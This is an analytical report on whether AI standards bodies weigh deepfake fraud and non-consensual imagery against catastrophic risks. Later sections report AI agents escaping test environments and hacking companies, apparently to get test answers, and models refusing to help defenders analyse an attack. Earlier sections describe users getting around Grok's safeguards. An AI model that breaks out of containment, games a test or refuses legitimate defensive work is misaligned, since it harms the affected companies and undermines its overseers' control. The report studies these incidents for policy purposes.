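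Enforcement has barely begun. The Brussels Times reports that on the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services. The Commission's draft guidelines on how the ban applies are open for comment until 8 January 2027. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no regulator for the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

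The EU went from the Grok scandal to a ban in eleven months, much faster than its standards bodies usually work. CEN and CENELEC's AI committee had existed for five years before its first harmonised standard, EN 18286, gained legal effect. In July's amending law, the EU postponed the rules that these standards support, citing late standards among other reasons. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The postponement matters little here because those rules were never mainly about deepfakes or catastrophes.

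### Britain's change of name

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. These risks included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects including AI-made child abuse images.

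The institute has shifted only partly from present-day harms to the national security focus its new name suggests. It dropped bias, but the government wrote fraud and child abuse imagery into its remit. The American centre's list of national security risks includes neither fraud nor child abuse imagery.

The institute's published model tests are less evenly balanced than its remit. Most concern hacking, chemistry and biology, how easily people can get around safeguards, and abilities that matter for loss of control, such as a model's ability to copy itself. The institute has also studied political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. Its public work on crime has more often been research on how offenders behave and what tools they can get. For example, it helped to fund the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey of nudify websites. Such research may well be more useful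 than another model test, since many of those sites don't run on the advanced models that developers submit for testing.

The institute has the staff to test models. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter praised it for recruiting experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by offering unusually high pay for government work and using its own team of head-hunters. They also observed that it had no regulation to enforce. The European Commission has extensive legal powers but, in the chairs' view, far too few technical staff to use them.

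In a separate British project, the government is working with Microsoft, other technology firms and academics on a common way to evaluate deepfake detectors, according to Professional Security's *Deepfake detection evaluation framework proposed*. Few official AI projects have given fraud and sexual imagery such equal attention. When the government announced the framework in February 2026, the minister Jess Phillips mentioned a grandmother deceived by a fake video of her grandchild, a woman whose picture has been altered, and a business that loses money to impostors.

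The announcement followed an exercise with more than 350 participants, including police, Interpol and representatives of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are forcing governments to rebuild digital trust* explains that the aim was to see how detectors perform in realistic conditions, without relying on sellers' claims. That aim is sensible, since Bengio and colleagues report that detectors are much less accurate outside the laboratory. But the framework assesses products that detect fakes, so a good result would not show whether a particular chatbot makes them.

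### What ISO leaves open

ISO and IEC's two main standards on managing AI risk apply to organisations of any kind. Auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance that builds on ISO 31000, so what counts as a risk depends on the organisation's own objectives.

A company that uses ISO/IEC 42001 decides which of its AI systems to include and how much risk it will accept. It then assesses the risks, chooses measures to control them, compares these with a list in the standard, and records why it has left out any on the list. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society. A face-swap company therefore can't ignore the people in the photographs, but in principle it could record the danger to them, judge it acceptable and still be certified.

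Neither standard sets an amount of fraud or a probability of disaster at which a company should stop, or provides a test for a dangerous model, so two certified companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same harm. This flexibility lets nearly everyone use the standards, but it may also lead companies to give catastrophic risks too little weight. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so one that considers only its own objectives has little reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one a thousand times larger. Such a company can also neglect fraud if the victims are strangers and nobody sues.

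The international bodies have done more specific work on provenance data. In January 2025, ISO and IEC published the first part of JPEG Trust, a framework for recording an image's origin and later changes. An industry coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft has also submitted its specification for "content credentials", a similar record, to ISO. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, brings such efforts together in a group called the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration. It has released the group's first two papers, one technical and one on policy (ITU, 2025).

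ITU presented the papers mainly as an answer to misinformation and disinformation. Provenance data could also help a bank check a document or a platform recognise an AI-made nude, and people designing a provenance format don't have to decide which of these uses matters most. But the format does nothing about pathogens or loss of control, so choosing to work on it still favours present-day harms.

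### Who covers what

The table lists the harms that each body or document addresses directly.

| Body or document | Fraud and impersonation | Sexual imagery | Hacking | Weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI TS 104 275 | Requirements and tests | Requirements and tests | No | No | No |
| EU code, safety chapter | Only as mass manipulation, or if the company lists it | Only if the company lists it | Large, sophisticated attacks | Yes | Yes |
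| Other AI Act rules on deepfakes | Labels | Labels and a ban | No | No | No |
| CEN-CENELEC's EN 18286 | No | No | No | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | In its remit | In its remit, chiefly child abuse images | Tests | Tests | Tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Organisation decides | Organisation decides |
| ISO, IEC and ITU work on provenance | Indirectly | Indirectly | No | No | No |

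## Do standards reduce deepfake fraud and sexual abuse imagery?

There is little direct evidence that any technical standard has reduced the number of victims of deepfake fraud or fake nudes. Model safeguards stop some casual users, but not someone running an open-weight model at home. Legal duties seem better at getting images taken down, although activity on three large forums mostly rose after the US Congress passed a law against this material. The most useful protections against deepfake fraud are mostly old ones, such as phoning back to verify a request, which work whether or not the criminal used AI.

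### Filtering and refusals

A developer can remove a category of images from the training data so that the model never learns to produce it. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a study of DeepNude, an early nudify program that could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women.

But models can also combine things they learned separately. A model that has seen clothed children and naked adults may be able to put the two together, so one proposal is to remove all images of children from the training data. Redmiles and Troncoso (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Making abuse images for a test would be a crime, so they counted how many attempts it took to get filtered models to draw a child wearing glasses. Even when the filter had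 missed only a small percentage of the pictures of children, some prompts worked after only a few more attempts than an unfiltered model needed.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new pictures, made this even easier. It could even add the concept of a child to a model trained without pictures of children. Redmiles and Troncoso conclude that current filters offer limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones, and that they make models worse at generating innocent pictures of children. Children in glasses are a common sight, so abuse imagery might take more attempts than this test suggests. Fine-tuning is a bigger problem because people already do it on a large scale. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) cites a count of nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake variants of image models, 96% of which targeted women.

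A company that runs a closed model can also refuse requests, by checking the prompt before the model generates an image and checking the image afterwards. Users look for wordings that get past both checks. Ding and colleagues cite reports that people got ChatGPT and Gemini to reduce women's clothing to bikinis, and that thousands of members of a Telegram channel worked on getting around Grok's limits. But a company that controls access can still reduce abuse quickly if it wants to. X did so in January 2026 by restricting Grok's public account to paying users, in response to public pressure rather than to comply with a standard.

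### Watermarks, provenance data and detectors

A watermark is a pattern that the generator hides in an image or recording, which the right software can detect but people don't notice. Provenance data usually travels with the file as a digitally signed record, so any later change to the record can be detected. A screenshot doesn't preserve the provenance data. A watermark may survive a screenshot, but redrawing the picture with a second AI model can erase many kinds, and someone with an open-weight model can often delete the code that adds the watermark. A picture with no watermark may therefore be a genuine photograph or a fake whose maker removed or avoided the watermark with little effort.

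Marks that show an image's origin help most when an honest person wants to prove something, such as where a news photograph came from. They do little for a girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her, but they could save police time in telling synthetic abuse images from real ones.

Automatic detectors don't need the forger's cooperation. They learn to spot small irregularities from examples of real and fake material, then give each new file a score. Somebody has to choose the cutoff for calling a file fake, and a stricter cutoff catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. Bengio and colleagues report that performance drops by roughly 50% on real-world deepfakes. This is unsurprising, because those deepfakes come from newer generators and have often lost detail as people forwarded them.

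When fakes are rare, most of the alarms from even a good detector can be false. Suppose a bank screens 100,000 video calls, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls. The detector will raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be right. If it catches only 60% of fakes outside the laboratory and flags 10% of genuine calls, that share falls to about 0.6%. These rates are invented, but the same calculation applies to any detector, so a bank buying one needs to know both error rates, not just overall accuracy.

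Deepfake detectors are designed to tell whether an image is fake, but a platform needs to know whether the person in a sexual image consented. A leaked photograph can be as abusive as a fake. Platforms can instead act on a victim's report and block the image from being uploaded again by using a hash, a short code that identifies copies of a known image. The chair of the FTC asked platforms to consider this and to share their hashes, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026). Hashing works only on images that someone has already reported. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that a generator can quickly produce many different pictures of the same woman, and she or her agent would have to report each one.

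### Eleven kinds of technology

Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred sources to sort the technologies behind AI-made NCII into 11 categories, which they group by five roles. The right-hand column gives one example of an attempted intervention at each point.

| Role | Technologies | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, models, and the apps or sites that people use to reach them | San Francisco's lawsuit against 16 nudify sites |
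| Distribution | Social media, dedicated sites and private messages | The US duty to remove reported images |
| Discovery | Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising and app stores | Apple's and Google's bans on nudify apps |
| Infrastructure | Sites that host models and code; hosting, domain and sign-in services | A ban on content based on real people at Civitai, a model-sharing site |
| Payment | Card companies and other payment processors | A request from 47 state attorneys general to cut off sellers |

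A standards body's rule for one of these leaves the other ten in place. When DeepNude's makers withdrew it under public pressure, its code appeared on GitHub. When Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018, many members moved to MrDeepfakes. Open-weight models make this worse, because even if the developer follows every requirement in ETSI's specification, a user can download the model and remove the safeguards.

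However, some parts of the deepfake supply chain involve far fewer companies than others. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify sites, in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and Google provided a sign-in button for 53. Video may have a similar bottleneck. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that a small number of open-weight models, including the Wan2.x family, are becoming the preferred tools for making sexual videos. It holds developers partly responsible when they train photorealistic models without effectively filtering out sexual content, fail to add sufficient safeguards and then publish the weights.

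A standard that the few developers of the underlying models followed before release would probably prevent more abuse than one written for hundreds of app makers. It wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded, and fine-tuning could undo much of its effect. But fine-tuning a model takes more work than uploading a photograph to an app.

Nobody keeps a shared record of all 11 technologies, which Ding and colleagues see as a serious obstacle to finding out what works. Without one, it is hard to tell whether Civitai's 2025 ban led to fewer nudify apps, though one would expect it to, since developers build some of them on models of the kind Civitai hosted.

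### The Take It Down Act

The United States has relied mainly on removal. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or longer if the image shows a minor, according to Brookings' *Addressing overlooked AI harms beyond the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

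An experiment on X shows why a legal duty might succeed where a company's own policy has failed. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-made nudes of people who do not exist. They reported 25 as copyright infringements, and X removed all of them within 25 hours. They reported the other 25 under X's policy against non-consensual nudity, and X had removed none of them three weeks later. Li says that legal pressure works where platform goodwill does not (quoted in Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*).

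A difference of 25 to 0 isn't due to chance, even in a small study. But the study covered only one platform, before the new duty existed, and US copyright law had given platforms a strong incentive to remove reported material since 1998. The new Act could take time to have the same effect.

Most of the evidence on compliance so far concerns whether platforms offer reporting forms. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 platforms in the week before the deadline and found a way to report a fake nude on all of them except Apple's App Store. X promises removal within 48 hours on its help page, *US Take It Down Act*, and accepts reports from people without an account. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment to see whether X keeps that promise.

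Harlan and colleagues reviewed the reporting screens of seven large platforms and found them confusing and burdensome. Platforms define non-consensual intimate imagery differently and put the option to report it in different menus. Most leave a reported image up while they consider the complaint, and in some cases a platform hides it only from the person who complained. Standards bodies could help using few resources. Harlan and colleagues want every platform to use the same reporting categories and a shared system for finding and removing copies across platforms. Victims would then not have to learn a different reporting system for each site.

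The Act is much weaker against the tools that make the images. In May the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that run nudify tools, threatening penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The agency objected that the companies apparently gave victims no way to request the removal of images from their sites. Under this part of the Act, such a company could add a form, honour the requests it receives and keep making new images. Almost half of the 29 undressing apps in the study that Bernard describes already offered some kind of takedown procedure.

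The Act's definition of an intimate image also leaves out bikini and lingerie pictures, as Techdirt notes, so it would not cover many of the images that Grok made. And the Act can harm people who have done nothing wrong, because platforms risk a fine for failing to remove a reported image but face no penalty for removing a lawful one in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by Indicator, fears false complaints against trans people, sex workers and political speech. Platforms could publish figures on how often false complaints occur and how quickly they remove real abuse, but the Act doesn't require them to.

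Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, come closest to measuring a wider effect. They studied three forums after the House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025 and the MrDeepfakes forum closed a week later. To estimate what would have happened without these events, they combined other pornographic sections of each forum into a "synthetic control", weighted to closely match earlier activity in the deepfake section. They then compared the two until the end of September.

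Deepfake activity rose above the control on five of seven measures and showed no significant change on the other two. On one forum, members posted 737 more items a week than expected. On 4chan's board for adult requests, the increase was about 3,300 posts a week. Of 1,000 opening posts sampled from that board, 86% were requests for fake sexual images, mostly of private people such as wives, classmates and colleagues.

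Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro write in places that the Act caused these increases, which is too strong a claim. The rise on the first forum began in March, before either event, and the 4chan result rests on a comparison with so few other boards that chance alone would produce it one time in ten. Former MrDeepfakes posters may have moved elsewhere. That probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because MrDeepfakes had only about 48,700 posts in its seven years, or roughly 130 a week, far fewer than the first forum gained. But it may have been much busier towards the end. The tools were also improving throughout.

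The study also ended eight months before platforms had to remove anything, so it shows that the prospect of a law did not visibly deter people, but it doesn't test whether removal works. Some of them were certainly following the news, as *It Takes a Forum* (2026) quotes a 4chan user who assured British members in August 2025 that they were "safe for now". Like the checks of reporting forms, the study doesn't show whether fewer people became victims. That would take surveys that ask the same questions before and after a measure takes effect, and the existing surveys differ too much to be compared.

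### App stores, payments and hosting

App-store bans have had a visible but temporary effect. Three months after the removals of January 2026, new nudify apps had replaced the old ones, and IBTimes UK reports that Apple then removed another 15 and Google seven. Users had downloaded the apps in the April test 483 million times and spent $122 million on them, though those totals include people who only wanted to put their own face on a film star. By June, app-store searches no longer turned up nudify apps. To find face-swap apps that never mention nudity, a store would have to test what each app does, as Daffalla and colleagues did. ETSI's pass/fail scenarios could give stores an agreed way to do this.

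In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked companies including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal to stop serving sellers of deepfake NCII. Most nudify apps make their money from subscriptions and credits, so losing card payments should hurt them. However, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite earlier research on other kinds of harmful content, in which sites that lost their usual income generally found another source, such as cryptocurrency. Also, 26 of the 29 apps in the study that Bernard describes offered a free trial or free tier, so blocking payments might ruin a business without stopping a boy who wants a single picture of a classmate.

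Direct action against deepfake sites has closed some of them. Ten of the 16 sites in San Francisco's 2024 lawsuit have shut down, according to Ding and colleagues, though the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found 181 sites in 2026. MrDeepfakes closed because a service provider dropped it. The US Justice Department seized several sites in June 2026 (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026), and the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 domains in September. Those domains had carried sexual fakes of about 1,200 people, according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #508* (2026). Those people benefit when a site goes offline, even if its users find another.

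Some lawmakers now want to ban nudify apps, as the EU has. Minnesota passed such a law, and xAI sued to block it. Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for these apps but thinks the Minnesota law is so broad that it violates the constitutional right to free speech.

A US Senate bill that passed committee in May 2026 would give a NIST document direct influence over developers. According to Harlan and colleagues, one section would require American intelligence agencies to check AI models for safeguards against sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, using NIST's Generative AI Profile or something comparable, and to remove systems that failed. Intelligence agencies are unlikely to buy nudify apps, but they do buy general-purpose models, and a developer that builds a safeguard for one large customer may well keep it for everyone else.

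### Identity checks and injected video

Fraudsters can defeat a bank's remote identity check by "injecting" a deepfake, which means feeding it directly into the system. In a talk reported in Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026), Chris Allgrove, who runs testing at a commercial laboratory, explained that fake video can enter through the camera feed, inside the app or device, or on its way to the company's servers. Sellers of identity checks disagree about which of these points they have to protect, so a bank could buy a certified product that leaves one of them unprotected.

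One defence against deepfakes flashes random shapes on the customer's screen and looks for their reflections in the customer's eyes. A deepfake would have to reproduce the reflections in the right order, in real time. Schuckers considers this one of many methods that appear effective, but the account of her talk gives no error rates.

Her laboratory has also found that in most of the standard deepfake collections that developers use to train detectors, the fake face doesn't match the person it is supposed to imitate. A bank's face-matching software would probably reject those fakes anyway, so a detector can do well on them without having learned to catch the fakes that would get through.

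The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies biometric products, has tightened its tests to bring them closer to NIST's guidelines on digital identity. It now requires more test subjects at one level and lower rates of false acceptance and false rejection. A false acceptance normally means that the system mistook a stranger for the customer. A deepfake deliberately copies the customer's face, so a product with a very low false acceptance rate can still accept one. Banks therefore need a separate test result for injection attacks.

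### Phoning back, slowing payments and making banks pay

Even a perfect identity check would not prevent most losses from AI-related fraud. Investment fraud made up 71% of the AI-related losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025, and its victims are usually real customers who send their own savings. Chatbot refusals don't help much either, because a scammer's friendly message looks like anyone else's.

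A call-back check means ringing the supposed sender on a number you already have, and it would probably have prevented the fraud at Arup. Staff can do it without knowing anything about AI or judging whether a face or voice is real. But it works only if the criminal is impersonating someone the victim can reach another way. It best suits business email compromise, which made up about 3% of the reported AI-related losses. It doesn't help someone who has spent months talking to a fraudulent investment adviser, because that person has no other number to ring and may not want one.

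Delaying a payment works for more kinds of fraud. It gives the victim time to talk to somebody and the bank time to check where the money is going. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to an extra 72 hours. The FBI team and its partner banks froze 72% of the money at stake in the cases they handled in 2024, so quick action can save a lot. Those cases were probably easier than average, since someone had noticed the fraud and reported it in time. A delay has to come before the money is converted into cryptocurrency, because nobody can normally reverse the transfer after that.

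Liability for fraud losses gives banks a reason to use such measures. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The receiving bank therefore loses money if it lets criminals open accounts. The rule applies whether or not the scam used a deepfake, so nobody has to prove that AI was involved. British losses were almost unchanged in 2024, but the rule applied for less than three months of that year, too short a time to judge its effect.

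Unlike a watermark, a refund also helps the victim even if the rule prevents no fraud. But the British rule doesn't cover payments abroad, or money that victims first move to their own cryptocurrency account and then send to the scammer. American banks generally have to refund transfers that a customer did not authorise, but not those that a fraudster talked the customer into making.

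## Should standards bodies give present harms as much weight as catastrophic risks?

Equal shares of staff and money would be hard to defend, because present harms and catastrophic risks need different kinds of work at very different costs. It is easier to defend a minimum requirement that any body whose scope covers both have working tests for both. Good evidence of harm is a reason to set requirements now, and the danger of irreversible harm is a reason to test models before release, but neither justifies excluding fraud or weapons from the harms a body covers.

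### Evidence of harm

In March 2024, 21 organisations, including Consumer Reports and the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote to Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes NIST. They wanted NIST to concentrate on harms that people already suffer. Their letter, CDT's *Ensuring “AI safety” into the future* (2024), accepts that new risks deserve "some attention" but calls the evidence on existential risk speculative in many ways. It also quotes a complaint about the quality of AI safety research that the US House Science Committee sent to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, in December 2023. The committee wrote that findings were "often self-referential" and had not been revised in response to expert criticism.

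The committee's complaint supports that position less than the signatories suggest. Poor research on a danger is a reason to do better research, but not necessarily to drop the subject. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who signed the committee's letter, later announced a bill to make NIST's AI testing centre permanent. Strictly requiring peer review would also rule out most of the fraud statistics that security companies publish.

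The 21 organisations had a better argument in NIST's tradition of measurement, because an institute can check a test of present harm against real cases. If one chatbot helps fraudsters more than another in a test, for example, investigators can look for traces of that chatbot in actual frauds. Nobody can check in this way whether a test correctly predicts that a model will help cause a pandemic.

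However, the letter's examples of current harm are lost jobs, biased medical treatment, wrongly denied benefits, abuses in policing, military uses of AI, and the water and energy that AI consumes, rather than fraud or fake nudes. NIST could therefore have addressed most of the letter's concerns without building any tests for deepfakes.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that existing evidence is skewed towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. They give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Those nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 28% chance of disaster on every flight would still have about a 5% chance of surviving nine in a row (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). A few years without an AI catastrophe are even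 weaker evidence, because developers replace their models every few months.

Opponents of regulation also demand evidence when they argue against work on present harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, who dismissed AI discrimination as a problem "that really doesn't exist" because he had seen no massive evidence of it. Groups that want NIST to wait for proof of catastrophic risk may hear their opponents demand the same proof of bias.

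Casper and colleagues propose separating rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. Thin evidence can justify delaying a ban, but it is also a reason to require risk assessments and incident reports immediately, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and describe them as independent of the type of risk. This is only partly true, because most apply to developers of the most advanced models, and many nudify tools run on small, old ones. But a standards body could easily extend some of the measures, for example by using the same incident form for a cloned-voice fraud and for an AI agent that broke into a company's systems.

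Governor Gavin Newsom took both sides when he vetoed a California bill in 2024 on AI models that could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. His veto message, reproduced in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), says that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but also that a solution must rest on an empirical analysis of where AI is heading. These demands can conflict, which is the evidence dilemma again. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that preparing for loss of control could take much technical work, and that waiting until the danger is clear might not leave enough time.

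### What the 2026 incidents add

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an enclosed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had hacked three companies during tests. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) explains that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a contractor, which had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta have also acknowledged incidents, and that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations its agents may have affected. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that by late September the companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

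OpenAI's case is more worrying because its agents found their own way out. But Anthropic's case shows how long a failure can go unnoticed. The earliest of its three incidents happened in April, and neither Anthropic nor the companies involved knew about it until the review in July.

Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 test runs, according to Digital Trends' *Once again, OpenAI and Anthropic AI models are going rogue*. A single run could include several of these actions, so the share of runs with at least one may be lower than the 16% those figures suggest. The institute had also deliberately given the agents internet access and relaxed some of their safeguards, so the results may not apply to the agents people use at work, which run under different conditions.

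These incidents are good evidence that agents can cross limits their operators meant to set, without anyone telling them to. They are much weaker evidence about how often this would lead to a disaster, and have no bearing on whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen. But they weaken the case for keeping loss of control out of standards until somebody has shown harm. Companies lost data and credentials, so the early, small-scale form of the problem is already a present-day harm. NIST could now write containment standards and still satisfy the principle in the 2024 letter.

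### Size and irreversibility

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) made the case to NIST for addressing catastrophic risks while the agency was drafting its main AI framework. It advised organisations to look beyond the most likely scenarios, and not to ignore a scenario because nobody can yet measure its probability or consequences, particularly if the consequences could be severe. Organisations should keep such risks on a register and review them regularly, it argued, and would benefit from doing so because a risk with large effects on society could also damage their reputation and sales or expose them to legal claims. The size of the possible loss gives a standards body a more direct reason to include such risks.

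Barrett and colleagues also proposed a scale for rating impacts, adapted from one that NIST uses for computer security. Deaths, life-threatening injuries and major financial losses are "high" impacts. Significant harm to a person that falls short of these is "moderate", so a fake nude that leaves a teenager afraid to go to school would probably be moderate by itself. But they include small harms that add up to a large one among the factors that can make an impact severe or catastrophic. Someone who follows their guidance could therefore rate fraud or sexual imagery as high too.

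The top of the scale has the opposite problem, because it groups together events of very different sizes. An event has a "very high" impact if it has multiple severe or catastrophic effects. A pandemic could meet that description, but so could a ransomware attack that bankrupts a hospital and kills two patients. The size argument depends on the enormous difference between these events.

A separate argument for giving extinction risks more weight is that extinction is irreversible. A committee can revise a poor fraud standard after seeing the losses, but it would have no chance to fix a standard that failed to prevent human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes existential risks, from which humanity could never recover, from catastrophic risks, which affect about 10% of the world's population but allow an eventual recovery. It argues against treating all AI risks as equally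 important.

On those definitions, the argument applies in full only to existential risks. An AI-assisted weapon that killed a million people would be one of the worst disasters in history, but the toll would be far below 10% of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people. The deaths would be irreversible, but humanity would recover. Some present harms are also irreversible, such as the spread of a fake nude online or the release of an open-weight model that can make one. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to test a model before release, whether it might help someone make a pathogen or a fake nude of a classmate, but a weaker reason to put every catastrophic risk above every present harm.

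Critics of the size argument reply that if the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny, disputed probability of catastrophe can outweigh present harms. The result then depends on a number that nobody can check. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists an estimate below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, and estimates of about 10–25% from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, a difference of at least a thousandfold. In a survey of AI researchers, estimates ranged from 0% to 100%.

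AI models' estimates of existential risk vary much less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' answers to the same survey question. The median was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is no reason to be more confident in the figure, because the models learned from much the same text, which probably included the same published guesses. The high estimates from Saeri and colleagues' expert panel are also opinions rather than observed frequencies.

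The uncertainty matters most if a standard contains a numerical limit. In *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments*, Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) suggested that a developer could promise to release a model only if it raised the chance of a biological attack on US soil by no more than 0.1%. They pointed out that nuclear operators already have to keep the estimated risk of a radiation leak below one in 100,000 a year. But nuclear engineers can test a pump thousands of times and combine the failure rates of its parts, and nobody has comparable data on terrorists' use of chatbots.

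*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that such estimates must rely mostly on modelling and expert judgement, and warns that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. When respectable experts differ a thousandfold, a company may be able to get a low estimate simply by choosing which expert to ask. Regulators could make this harder by checking the estimates or requiring several outside assessors, but the data needed would still be missing.

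Some decisions don't require an agreed probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests asking which assumptions matter, what evidence would change the assessment, and which measures would work under a range of plausible conditions. A tested procedure for shutting down an agent costs little and is worth having whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. Delaying every new model by a year is much more expensive, so the estimate matters more. The size argument therefore justifies quite a lot of early work on catastrophic risks, but it can't show that they deserve most of a standards body's budget.

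### Which methods carry over

The organisations that wrote to Raimondo described methods for dealing with today's harms as "evergreen". If they are right, a body that starts with present harms will also be preparing for future ones. Their letter lists five such methods, and the table shows how each fares against the harms considered here.

| Method | Fraud and fake nudes | Weapons and loss of control | Does it carry over? |
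|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Ask for scam messages or nudes and count refusals | Ask for dangerous chemistry; watch agents in an enclosed environment | Largely, but weapons tests need specialists, and a model may notice it is being tested |
| Explainability | Of little use to victims | Might reveal that a model is deceiving its operators | Hardly |
| Impact assessment | Ask victims and study complaints | Build scenarios with experts | The procedure does, but the evidence differs |
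| Ongoing measurement | Count cases | Count near misses | Partly |
| Remedying harm | Refund money and remove images | Shut the system down before harm spreads | Hardly |

Near misses, such as an AI agent getting past a barrier but doing little damage, are the most useful link between present and future harms. A standards body that counts only disasters will record zero every year until the first one. If it also counts near misses, it can see whether the problem is growing. Aviation regulators do much the same, and a reporting system built for deepfakes could probably accept near-miss reports with a few extra fields.

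*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) looked for shared methods in 3,555 research papers published up to July 2025. Half came from two conferences on AI ethics, a field that mostly studies existing harms such as discrimination. The other half came from AI safety, which pays more attention to what advanced models might do. Researchers in both fields worked on improving benchmarks and addressing weak governance and malicious use, including "jailbreaks", which get a model past its safeguards. But only ethics researchers included the people affected by AI systems in designing them, and nearly all the work on tracing a model's internal calculations came from safety.

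About 95% of the papers contained no serious discussion of the other field. Only 59 were attempts to bring the two fields together, and none of those covered how well systems withstand attack, a topic in about a fifth of the papers without such discussion. This looks like a missed opportunity, because a method for making a model keep refusing under pressure would help against both fake nudes and weapons instructions.

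Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used an AI model to sort the papers, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. When they rated a sample themselves, their ratings at first agreed only loosely with the model's, and they changed some of their ratings after reading the model's reasons. The ethics papers are mainly about fairness, so the study is better evidence about bias than about fraud.

A safeguard against one harm can hinder efforts to prevent another. When Hugging Face discovered the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it asked Anthropic's models to help analyse the attack. BTPM reports that they refused because their safeguards treated analysing an attack the same as launching one. Hugging Face used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. A good cyber test should therefore measure how often a model refuses to help defenders as well as how often it helps attackers.

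Refusal tests and incident reports developed for present harms are also useful for catastrophic risks. Refunds and image removal are much less transferable, and a team that spent five years on fraud would still know little about pathogens. Some methods developed for catastrophic risks are also useful for present harms. Fraud researchers, for example, need uplift studies, which governments have so far developed mainly for weapons. This overlap is a good reason for the two groups of specialists to work together, but it does not show which harm a standards body should tackle first.

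### Who else can act

A standards body with limited staff should consider which work would go undone without it. Police forces investigate fraud, British banks refund many victims, and the FTC has threatened nudify companies with penalties. Few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Someone who accepts that fraud does more damage today could still want NIST's specialists to spend most of their time on weapons.

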